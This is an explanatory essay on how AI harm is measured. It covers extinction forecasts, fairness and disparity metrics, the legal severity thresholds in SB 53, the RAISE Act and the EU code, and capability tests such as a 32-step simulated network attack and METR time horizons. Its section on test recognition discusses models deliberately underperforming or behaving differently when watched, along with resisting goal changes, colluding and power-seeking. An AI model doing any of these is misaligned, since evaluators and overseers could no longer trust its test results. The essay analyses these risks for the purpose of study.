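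These numbers are so large because, in this set-up, only one event in a hundred is rare enough for the forecasters to disagree about it. An organiser who suspected a forecaster of exaggerating could ask her only about very unlikely events. If she gave a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none happened, the probability of that result under her own forecasts would be about 5%. Exaggeration can therefore be detected for ordinary rare events. The objection about comparison remains, since someone who judges lightning strikes and bank failures well might still be very bad at forecasting AI.

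Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for giving zero probability to something that happens is infinite, which they say makes it rational to report the upper end of an uncertain range. This argument about scoring is weaker. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that the risk is 0.01% and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 10%. Under a proper scoring rule, she gets her best expected score by reporting the average, about 1%. This is a hundred times the figure she thinks most likely, but it is the right one for calculating expected harm.

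Scoring forecasts by agreement does not reassure skeptics, because the tournament's medians are now public. Future participants who want to match one another could start from those medians and adjust slightly, so estimates might converge without anyone having learned anything.

They still support forecasts of milestones, such as AI's effects on jobs, where people can build a relevant record. On extinction, they want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help across a range of risk levels, even if the risk is negligible.

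### Deciding without an estimate

Defenders of forecasting answer that words like "negligible" are also estimates, only vaguer ones. Readers can take "very unlikely" to mean anything from one in ten to one in a million. Defenders also point to forecasts of war, which has no clean comparison group either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, and the invasion began on 24 February. That was a success, but invasions have many precedents, and the outcome was known within weeks.

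A stronger reason to use numbers is that people can check them for consistency even when they can't check them against the world. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million. She also says that an AI cyberattack which cut off America's electricity for a day would raise her estimate to one in a thousand, and that she gives such an attack a 1% chance. Her answers imply a risk of at least

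0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000, ten times what she said. She has to change one of her three numbers. Had she said "negligible", "more worrying" and "unlikely", nobody would have noticed.

Declining to estimate also leaves an estimate hidden in the decision. Imagine a rule that would delay useful medical software, at a cost of 1,000 lives, and would halve the chance of a disaster that kills 10 million people. Counting only lives, the rule breaks even when

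probability × ½ × 10 million = 1,000

which gives a probability of 1 in 5,000. A government that rejects the rule on these grounds is acting as if the risk is lower than that, and one that adopts it is acting as if the risk is higher. Refusing to name a figure doesn't change this.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that are worthwhile even at zero risk, which need no probability estimate. But some choices, including whether to restrict AI development, are good at one level of risk and bad at another. A commenter on their essay asked why policies should have to work if the risk is negligible but not if it is high. The commenter also noted that Narayanan and Kapoor call restrictions likely to increase existential risk, which is itself a claim about probabilities and needs the same kind of support.

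A government that knows the break-even figure still has to judge whether the risk is above or below 1 in 5,000, and if informed people disagree by a factor of 100, that judgement will be hard to defend to those who bear the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a median of 3% can't settle the matter as a measured accident rate could, but their argument gives much less reason to keep the number out of the discussion.

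### What can go wrong with an observed gap

Disparity metrics look much easier to check than forecasts because people with the data can recalculate them, as the reanalyses of ProPublica's COMPAS data show. But recalculating a gap tests only the arithmetic and the handling of the data. If the records are wrong, the recalculation will repeat the error.

Arrest records show how this happens. Take two invented groups of 1,000 defendants, in each of which 400 people reoffend. A score flags 280 of those 400 and 120 of the 600 who do not reoffend, so it treats the groups identically. Police arrest 75% of the reoffenders in group A and 50% in group B, whether or not the score flagged them. An analyst who counts arrests as reoffending gets these results:

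| | True rate, both groups | Measured, group A | Measured, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 20% | 27% | 33% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Share of flags that were right | 70% | 53% | 35% |

The analyst finds two gaps between the groups that do not exist. Group B appears to have more false positives because police miss more of its reoffenders, and a flagged person who reoffends without being caught is counted as a false positive. The score also appears more accurate for group A because police watch that group more heavily. More data would make these figures more precise but would not correct the error.

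Data on group membership can be missing too. If a lender has not recorded its customers' race, an auditor might guess it from their names and addresses. Suppose the true error rates are 20% and 10% in two groups of equal size, and the auditor puts one person in five in the wrong group at random. The measured rates will be 18% and 12%, so the gap will shrink from 10 percentage points to 6. If the wrong guesses are not random, the gap could shrink further, grow or reverse.

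Rare errors cause the same difficulty as rare catastrophes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1% and 2%, at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 2,300 people in each group. For rates of 0.01% and 0.02%, the auditor needs about 235,000 in each group. The difference in how easily disparities and forecasts can be checked is therefore partly a difference in how common the events are. For example, forecasts of next month's oil price are easier to check than a racial gap in wrongful arrests that happen a few times a decade.

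People usually want to know about a gap because they have to decide what to do next, and that decision requires a forecast. Someone who uses the Broward County results to predict how a score will treat defendants in another county assumes that the people, police and judges there are similar enough. Unlike a forecast of extinction, this prediction can be tested within a year or two if the new county keeps records.

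Publishing either kind of number can also change what it describes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that forecasts can speed up or slow down the developments they predict by moving money and attracting regulation. A warning that leads a government to prevent a disaster will look like a false alarm. Similarly, a company may fix a disparity after an audit exposes it, so a later audit that finds no gap would not show that the first was wrong.

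### Reproducible, accurate and about harm

Whether a number is reproducible, whether it is accurate and whether it measures harm are separate questions. A second analyst with the same data should get the same gap in false positive rates. She can also recalculate a forecast's median from the panel's answers, but a new panel asked the same question may give quite a different figure. Publishing participants' reasons would help readers understand that difference but would not remove it.

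The accuracy of either measure depends on facts outside the calculation. For COMPAS, surveys of victims and studies of policing can show roughly how far arrests differ from actual offending. There is no such partial record for extinction by 2100, so even if an estimate of 3% were an excellent judgement on today's evidence, neither its author nor her critics could demonstrate it.

A forecast of human extinction is easier to justify as a measure of harm than an observed disparity is, because extinction would obviously be harmful. The forecast loses this advantage if the question asks about something vaguer, such as "disempowerment". A gap in false positive rates needs more explanation because the harm depends on what a flag leads to.

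## What do severity thresholds and capability tests measure?

Governments and AI companies act on catastrophic risk without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. They set a severity threshold, which is the amount of harm that counts as catastrophic, then run capability tests to check whether an AI system has abilities that could help cause that much harm. Neither the threshold nor the tests measure how likely that harm is.

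### Where current texts draw the line

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The enacted text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that such a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

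The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act originally set its severity threshold at 100 people or $1 billion. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that a March 2026 amendment replaced this with California's definition. The amendment also removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and a requirement to hire an independent auditor every year. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, and New York will from January 2027, but neither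 law forbids them to release a model that could cause a catastrophe.

Developers can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, developers define their own measurable risk tiers in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The code sets no threshold in deaths or euros. Developers also estimate the probability and severity of each risk, though a word such as "moderate" is enough. Unlike the American laws, the code commits them to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

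OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets a much higher bar, defining severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* used the same dollar figure but referred only to "many individuals". Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026, describes its thresholds in words. The higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons covers help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

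| Text | People killed or badly injured | Money | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 | Over $1 billion | Single incident of a listed kind |
| New York, original | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Weapons or autonomous conduct |
| New York, amended | More than 50 | Over $1 billion | Same as California |
| EU code | No figure | No figure | Tiers based on abilities |
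| OpenAI | Thousands | Hundreds of billions | Abilities in tracked categories |
| Anthropic | No figure | No figure | Abilities described in words |

These figures look more like political or managerial choices than results of a calculation. None of the texts explains why a catastrophe should require more than 50 victims, and an earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee.

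### What a cut-off leaves out

Any cut-off treats similar harms differently. An attack that injures 50 people falls below California's threshold, while one that injures 51 exceeds it and counts the same as one that kills 50,000. Analysts who compare two risks above the threshold still need to know how large each one is.

The list of qualifying events excludes more harms than the numerical threshold does. In the hospital example, a faulty software update could disable triage everywhere and kill 2,000 people, 40 times California's threshold. Those deaths would probably not count as a catastrophe, even if the software ran on a model the law covers, because the update would not be a weapon, a cyberattack, one of the listed crimes or an escape from control.

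Harm spread over many events can also fall outside the definition. Suppose an AI agent steals $1,000 from each of 1.2 million people, totaling $1.2 billion. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes a draft of SB 53 that covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which would probably have included these thefts. The enacted law keeps only "single incident". A court might still treat the thefts as one incident, but the deletion makes that harder to argue.

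A severity threshold can rank two risks in the opposite order from their expected deaths. A cyberattack that would kill 60 people and has a 1% chance of happening each year would cause 0.6 expected deaths a year. A faulty medical chatbot that kills ten people in each of 30 unrelated incidents a year would cause 300, but only the cyberattack fits the legal definition.

OpenAI says in its framework that it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that it handles lesser harms by other means. This is a reasonable way to divide work inside a company, but it can leave some harms with less testing. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the company stopped assessing models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people, for example to swing elections. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates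 risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five criteria that a danger must now meet: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. A slow change in what voters believe could easily fail more than one of these.

The EU code does list manipulation among four risks that every signatory must assess, along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Developers must also consider other risks, including discrimination. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the code. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company applies its practices to the Californian and European rules, but OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

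Reporting duties start at much lower levels of harm. Under the EU code, a developer must report within ten days if its model led to a single death, and within 15 days if it led to a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A discriminatory hiring decision could therefore require a report. California requires a report of even one injury if it resulted from loss of control over a model.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

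The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network for AI agents to attack. The full attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a limit of 10 million tokens (the small pieces of text a language model reads and writes), the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for the oldest model to 9.8 for the newest.

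Raising the token budget to 100 million improved performance by up to 59% and required no special skill from the person running the model. A model tested on a small budget may therefore score low mainly because the testers stopped early.

The best run completed 22 steps, or 69% of the total. An expert would have needed about six hours for those steps and 14 hours for the whole attack, so measured by expert time, the agent was only 43% of the way through. The step count makes progress easy to follow, but the steps are not equally hard.

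In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, the institute reported that this Anthropic model had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. Ten attempts are few, and a 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. An attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a high rate, however. With a 30% chance per attempt,

chance of at least one success in ten attempts = 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

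This calculation assumes that nobody notices the failures. The simulated network had no active defenders, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. The test does show that a model can link many skills into one attack, which tests of each skill alone would not reveal.

### How long a task can a model complete?

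METR measures ability in units of human time. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long a skilled person needs for each. It then fits a curve to the model's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, and k controls how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is 12 hours and k is 1, the model should complete 92% of one-hour tasks, 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. A model with a 12-hour horizon therefore can't be relied on to do a day's work correctly. The horizon is measured in human time, and the model may finish much faster than a person would.

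METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and estimates that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected its modelling, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026 it could give only a lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

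A strong model's horizon is hard to estimate because METR has few very long tasks, and the model may complete most of them. Suppose the ten longest tasks in a test each take people 16 hours, and k is still 1. A model that completes six of them has an estimated horizon of 24 hours, while one that completes eight has an estimated horizon of 64 hours. Completing two more tasks more than doubles the estimate, and both estimates are longer than any task in the test. If a model completes all ten, these tasks put no upper limit on its horizon.

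New, longer tasks would let the test measure more capable models, but they are expensive to make. To time a task that takes a month, METR would have to pay skilled people to spend months on it, or rely on estimates. Models may also improve faster than testers can prepare such tasks.

Even an exact time horizon would measure only ability at a certain type of work. A model with a longer horizon could repair a hospital's software or break into it, and most of METR's tasks are unrelated to harm. Safety researchers track the trend in horizons because many of the abilities they fear, such as running a long attack without help, require a model to stay on course through many steps.

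### Novices in a biology laboratory

A model can answer hard questions about biology without making anyone better at laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices in the laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and language models. Over the summer of 2025, participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus.

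The main outcome was whether someone completed the whole sequence. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), so the models did not make novices competent in virology.

The study had too few successes to rule out that the models helped. A rough 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6 in favour of the group with models. The study would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% rate.

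They also combined the results of the individual tasks, most of which far more people completed. This analysis, which they had not planned, suggests that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes a moderate hindrance, no effect and a large benefit. The estimate points towards some help, but gives someone who expected none little reason to change their mind.

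A modest benefit could matter if a person has to complete several tasks in a row. If the chance of completing each of five independent tasks rises from 50% to 70%, the chance of completing all five rises from 3% to 17%. Real tasks are not independent, since a careful person tends to do well at all of them, so this calculation exaggerates the combined effect.

Random assignment makes the trial much better evidence about the models' effect than a quiz would be. Its main weakness is that companies have since replaced the models it tested. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who could make different mistakes and ask better questions.

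### From a test result to a release decision

OpenAI's framework has two main levels of dangerous ability. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a model at the Critical level could open new ones. In the April 2025 version, a model would reach Critical in cybersecurity if it could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

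In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. On 7 August, Reuters reported that the company could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and had paused internal work on it that did not meet stronger security controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level.

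Two days later the company began to release it to selected organisations. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. So when the model reached the Critical level, OpenAI restricted who could use those abilities but still released the model. Whether that was safe enough depends on how well the refusals hold up and whom OpenAI trusts with full access, and a test of hacking skill doesn't measure either.

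Anthropic's decisions also involve judgement about what a result means. In the system card it released with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, the company stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Both statements can be true, because a model can help experts considerably without meeting the threshold's description. But another reader of the same evidence could place the threshold elsewhere.

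When testers are unsure, someone has to decide which mistake is worse. Treating a model as Critical until tests rule that out will delay some harmless products, but waiting for proof that it is Critical will let some dangerous models through. OpenAI took the cautious approach with its first High model, though no law required it to. SB 53 leaves each large developer to define the abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, so two companies could get the same test result and classify their models differently.

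### What lies between ability and harm

A model that can break into a hospital's network will not harm anyone unless a person directs it to, or it does so unprompted, and the hospital's defences fail. For deliberate misuse, the connection looks roughly like this:

extra successful attacks = people who would try × share who get access × added chance of success × share that defences fail to stop

Suppose 200 people a year want to attack hospitals, and 10% of them get past a model's safeguards. The model raises their chance of success on an undefended network from 5% to 30%, and defences fail to stop one in five of these attacks:

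200 × 0.10 × (0.30 − 0.05) × 0.20 = 1 extra attack a year

The 30% is similar to the result from the institute's network, but the other numbers are invented. If 2,000 people wanted to attack, the answer would be ten a year. If safeguards kept out all but 1% of the original 200, it would be one every ten years. More runs on the simulated network would improve only the 30% estimate. Some researchers build models that supply the other factors and convert test scores into financial losses.

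The formula subtracts the 5% because some attackers would succeed without the model. SB 53 similarly excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form. The biology trial directly measured the difference a model makes, since its control group had the internet. The network test had no control group of human attackers working without AI, so it shows what a model can do but not how much it adds.

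Defences can change too, since a hospital might use the same model to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. Under the EU code, developers should consider this balance between attack and defence, as well as the number, skill and motivation of people who might misuse a model.

The risk of losing control of a model depends on the model's own tendencies rather than a criminal's intentions. Testers usually measure ability by instructing a model to do something dangerous. To measure a tendency, they have to observe what the model does without being asked, as in the Hugging Face incident. The EU code's list of tendencies includes resisting changes to goals, colluding with other models, and discriminatory bias. A test of ability can miss both bias and power-seeking.

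### When a model can recognise a test

Test results are useful only if a model would behave similarly outside the test. A model that can tell it is being tested might perform badly on purpose, or follow rules it would break in ordinary use. The score would then have low construct validity, because it would partly measure how well the model recognised the test.

Under the EU code, developers should minimise the chance that a model deliberately underperforms, which the code treats as a form of deception. They should also avoid the more ordinary problem of testers failing to bring out a model's abilities because they give it poor instructions, too few tools or too small a budget. Both problems make a model look less capable than it is, and it can be difficult to tell from a low score alone which one occurred.

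Success at a task is easier to interpret than good or bad behaviour. A model that completes all 32 steps of an attack is able to complete them, whether or not it recognised the network as a simulation. But a model may behave well because it recognised the test. It may also carry out a simulated break-in because it considers the exercise harmless, even if it would refuse to break into a real network.

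Realistic tests reduce the problem, and testers can compare behaviour in tests with records of ordinary use. Neither method can prove that a model would behave the same way in a rare situation with higher stakes than any it has encountered.

### Do the tests overstate or understate danger?

The best argument for capability tests is that they can measure a dangerous ability before it causes harm, whereas incident databases can record a catastrophe only after it happens. The UK institute, for example, could track models' improvement at attacking networks before any of them completed an attack. Engineers can also repeat a test with one condition changed to see what difference it makes, which they can't do with a forecast about 2100.

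Sceptics can point out that most tests leave out the obstacles that usually stop attackers. The institute's network had no defenders. In biology, a model may write excellent answers, but the person who reads them may still contaminate the sample. Someone who treated success in a simulation as a measure of real risk would overestimate that risk, possibly by a large factor.

Other weaknesses can instead make a test understate a model's abilities. A larger budget can raise a score, and customers may connect a model to tools that the testers never tried. A fixed set of tasks can also miss abilities that nobody thought to test. The EU code calls for developers to leave a safety margin for such errors but doesn't specify its size.

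A capability test is most reassuring when a model fails badly despite skilled testers, good tools and a generous budget, because the model then probably can't yet cause the harm being tested for. As models begin to succeed, the result becomes a much weaker guide to risk, which increasingly depends on access, defences and intentions. Once models complete nearly every task, the test can no longer distinguish a somewhat dangerous model from a much more dangerous one.

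## What do totals hide, and what do group gaps hide?

Incident counts and estimates of expected harm are totals across everyone, while disparity metrics measure differences between groups, regardless of the total. Either kind of measure can make a bad system look acceptable, and the two can rank the same systems in opposite order.

### Three systems, three rankings

Suppose a town has two groups of 1,000 people, A and B, and must choose one of three AI systems. Every harm is equally serious. System X harms 10 people in group A and 30 in group B each year. System Y harms 40 in each group. System Z has a 1 in 20 chance each year of harming all 2,000 people, and otherwise harms nobody.

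| | System X | System Y | System Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms in a usual year, group A | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| Harms in a usual year, group B | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| Gap between the groups' rates | 2 points | 0 | 0 |
| Total in a usual year | 40 | 80 | 0 |
| Expected harms per year | 40 | 80 | 100 |

Judged by the gap, only X has a problem, because its harms are three times as common in group B. Z would have no gap even in the year it harmed everyone. Judged by the usual yearly count, Z is the best of the three. But its expected harm is the highest:

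0.05 × 2,000 = 100 a year

X has the lowest expected harm, both for the whole town and for group B. A member of group B has a 3% chance of harm each year under X, 4% under Y and 5% under Z. A town that looked only at the gap would therefore reject the system that is safest for the group it was trying to protect. If it chose Z, it might not discover the mistake for a long time, since the chance of ten years without any harm is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

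X could still be unfair. If its developer could easily cut the harms in group B from 30 to 10, the town would have good reason to demand it, and the gap would prompt someone to ask whether the developer could do so.

### What a total leaves out

X's total would still be 40 if it harmed 20 people in each group, or 40 in group B and none in group A. The total also doesn't show whether the same people suffer again and again. Over ten years, X causes 300 harms in group B. If these fall at random each year, the number of people who suffer at least one is

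1,000 × (1 − 0.97¹⁰) ≈ 263

But if the system fails people with sparse medical records, and their records never improve, the same 30 people could suffer ten harms each.

A disparity metric has the same weakness if it counts events instead of people. In 2022 Meta settled a discrimination case with the US Justice Department by agreeing to balance the audiences of housing ads. The settlement's metric compares the mix of people who see an ad with the mix eligible to see it, but it counts every showing separately. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced.

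The settlement also sets its targets as a share of ads, so an ad with 1,000 showings counts as much as one with a million. One target lets Meta leave 19% of ads too unbalanced by race. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all showings. Meta could therefore meet the target even if most showings came from unbalanced ads. Imana and colleagues describe this loophole but do not claim that Meta uses it.

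### Closing a gap by levelling down

The gap for Y is zero, although Y harms twice as many people as X. A gap also leaves out how bad each harm is, and it can shrink when total harm rises. If the operator of X made it less safe for group A, so that it harmed 30 people in each group, the gap would disappear and the total would rise from 40 to 60. Philosophers call this levelling down, because it makes group A worse off without helping anyone in group B.

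Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that common methods of enforcing fairness lead to levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off. They imagine a system that predicts who will develop lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its developers can flag more Black patients, which catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. When the developers decide they can't accept any more false alarms, a gap remains. They could still close it by relabeling some high-risk white patients as low risk. The system would then miss more cancers in white patients without finding any more in Black patients.

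Developers can make the better-off group worse off without intending to, because they usually look for the most accurate system that meets a fairness rule. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some of these. Raising one group's rate and lowering the other's therefore loses less accuracy than closing the whole gap by raising one group's rate. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found that the worse-off group gained while the better-off group lost, which the gap alone would not show.

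That experiment doesn't show that the loss was avoidable, so Mittelstadt and colleagues also tried setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. On census data about income, they could "level up", raising the share of women who got a positive decision until it matched the men's, without lowering the men's share. However, overall accuracy dropped more. They accept that levelling up may also take extra resources in practice. For example, a hospital with 500 scanning appointments can't usefully flag 600 patients.

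They also accept that levelling down is sometimes justified. A county in Oregon, for example, stopped issuing all marriage licences until the state decided whether same-sex couples could marry. But that was a temporary step towards giving more people a benefit, and a developer who adjusts a threshold to satisfy a formula rarely has such a plan.

Imana and colleagues tested a balancing system that Meta uses in its advertising by running 36 pairs of identical ads, one with the system and one without. The system reduced imbalance. For race, imbalance was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it. However, the balanced ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost 12% more. In four of six pairs for a hair product, both of the groups they compared saw less of the ad when it was balanced.

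The experiment was small, with a budget of $20 per ad. The researchers also had to show the two copies to different audiences, so competition from other advertisers may explain part of the difference. They also tested an alternative based on splitting an ad's budget. It reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, which suggests that balance did not require reaching fewer people.

### A stricter rule that helps neither group

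A fairness rule can even hurt the group it is supposed to help. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, prove this for a linear support vector machine, a standard method that separates people with a straight boundary. Everyone on one side gets a desired label, such as approval for a loan. The fairness rule limits how strongly group membership can go together with distance from the boundary:

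|covariance of group membership and distance from the boundary| ≤ ε

A smaller ε makes the rule stricter. A group's welfare is the share of its members who get the desired label.

Their results apply when the rule is strict enough to change the boundary. From any such starting point with ε above zero, the rule can be tightened further by some amount without changing anyone's label. The system then looks fairer, but neither group gains anything. In some cases, a tighter rule leaves both groups with fewer desired labels. For example, approval rates of 50% and 40% might fall to 36% and 33%. The gap would shrink from 10 percentage points to 3, but the group with the lower rate would lose 7 points. In the same census income data, Hu and Chen found tightenings that made groups worse off.

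This happens because tightening the rule moves the boundary, and people near it can cross in either direction. The proof shows that a stricter rule can do damage, but not that it usually does. It also covers only two groups and a rule that is a proxy for a gap in approval rates, though Hu and Chen argue that similar rules have the same problem. Their definition of welfare is simple, since it counts every approval as a benefit, even though a loan that someone can't repay may leave them worse off. Even so, the result is reason not to assume that a smaller gap means a better outcome for the disadvantaged group.

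### Groups within groups

System Y harms 40 people in each group, but suppose each group has 500 men and 500 women and the harms fall like this:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10 of 500 (2%) | 30 of 500 (6%) | 40 of 1,000 |
| Group B | 30 of 500 (6%) | 10 of 500 (2%) | 40 of 1,000 |
| Total | 40 of 1,000 | 40 of 1,000 | 80 of 2,000 |

Women in group A and men in group B are three times as likely to be harmed as everyone else, but an auditor who compared only A with B, or only men with women, would find no gap.

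Auditors can look for hidden gaps by checking every combination of traits, but each combination soon has too few people to give a reliable rate. Adding five age bands would divide the town into 20 cells of 100 people. If everyone had the same 3% risk, each cell would average three harms, but there would be about an 81% chance that at least one cell had six or more. An auditor could easily report that the system was twice as dangerous for older women in group B, for example, when it was equally dangerous for everyone. To estimate each cell's rate as precisely as the rate for a group of 1,000, the auditor would need 1,000 people in each cell, or 20,000 in total.

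Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, measures how much of this is noise. The study applies four methods of reducing unfairness to prediction tasks built from American census surveys, then examines the cases in which a method narrowed a gap by race or sex by at least one percentage point. In 69.9% of them, results for combinations of race and sex got worse, either because a gap widened or because accuracy fell for the worst-served combination. But the same thing happened in 55.0% of comparable cases when Tomar reran the ordinary model with a different random seed, which also changed the sample. More than three-quarters of the apparent problem could therefore be noise.

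One method, which sets a separate threshold for each group to equalise error rates, caused nearly all of the excess. It lost 13.3 percentage points of accuracy both overall and for the worst-served combination, so it mostly levelled down. On a measure closer to what the method tries to maximise, it lost 5.7 points overall and 3.2 for the worst-served combination. Few auditors would have recommended most of these versions anyway, because only 1.7% of the method's improvements stayed within one point of the ordinary model's accuracy.

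Tomar also left out any combination with fewer than 25 people in the test data, so the results don't cover the smallest groups. New York City's 2% rule for hiring audits can also leave the smallest groups unmeasured.

### Insults, lost trust and small losses

Some harms hardly appear in either kind of measure. Suppose an image generator draws criminals as members of group B far more often than as members of group A. An auditor can count the pictures and report a gap, but the gap doesn't measure how the pictures affect people. Members of group B may suffer from the stereotype without ever using the software. Including that harm in an estimate of expected harm would require knowing how many people the stereotype affects and how badly.

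Equal treatment can also be demeaning. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe how the city of Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools when it had to desegregate them. The US Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1971. Black and white residents then had equal access, because neither group could use the pools. A total could include the swimming that everyone lost, but not the insult to Black residents, who could see that the city would rather close its pools than integrate them.

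Loss of trust can remove people from the data. If members of group B hear that a hospital's triage system misses patients like them, some may stay home when they are ill. Neither the system's error rates nor its incident reports will include them. If the people who stay away are the ones the system serves worst, the measured gap between groups may even shrink.

Small losses can also build up. Suppose many employers use the same hiring software, and it gives members of group A a 5% chance of an interview for each application and members of group B a 4% chance. The impact ratio is 0.8, which just passes the four-fifths rule, and no single rejection looks like an incident. But if each person makes 50 applications and the results are independent, the chance of getting no interview at all is

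group A: 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8%

group B: 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 13%

The results probably wouldn't be independent, because software that marks a person down for something in their CV will do so at every employer that uses it. More people would then get no interviews at all, and an auditor who studied one employer at a time would miss them.

### Who would suffer first in a catastrophe?

Forecasts of an AI catastrophe usually give one probability for the whole world. Critics can object that this ignores who would suffer first, but one can reply that extinction would kill everyone, leaving no disparity between groups to measure.

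The reply is right about extinction, but it doesn't cover smaller catastrophes or the events that lead up to a larger one. The LEAP panel, for instance, forecast the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population. Nearly nine in ten people could survive that, and the forecast doesn't distinguish between deaths spread across the world and deaths concentrated in countries with weak hospitals and power grids.

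Suppose System Z's disaster always reaches group B first, and half the time someone stops it before it reaches group A. Group B's yearly risk is still 5%, but group A's falls to 2.5%. Expected harm falls from 100 to 75, below Y's 80, and the gap in risk is 2.5 percentage points, larger than X's. In most years, the records would still show no harm to anyone.

The critics make a good case that the estimates need more detail, but not that the overall probability is wrong. That detail would be hard to supply, because forecasters already differ enormously on the worldwide figure and separate percentages for each region would mostly add guesswork. It may be more realistic to ask who depends on the systems likely to fail first. The answer can guide where to put backups even if nobody agrees on the probability.

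### What finer figures would cost

Most of these blind spots have a remedy, but some remedies are much cheaper than others.

| What the headline figure hides | What to report as well | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Which group suffers | A rate for each group | Records of group membership, and less precise rates |
| Repeated harm | People harmed, as well as events | Records that follow each person over time |
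| Harm to everyone, and levelling down | Each group's rate before and after a change | Very little, since the gap already uses these rates |
| The size of each harm | Separate rates for minor and serious harm | Follow-up of each case, with few serious ones to count |
| Groups within groups | A rate for each combination | Many more people |
| Rare disasters | Their probability and the number of likely victims | A forecast that is hard to check |

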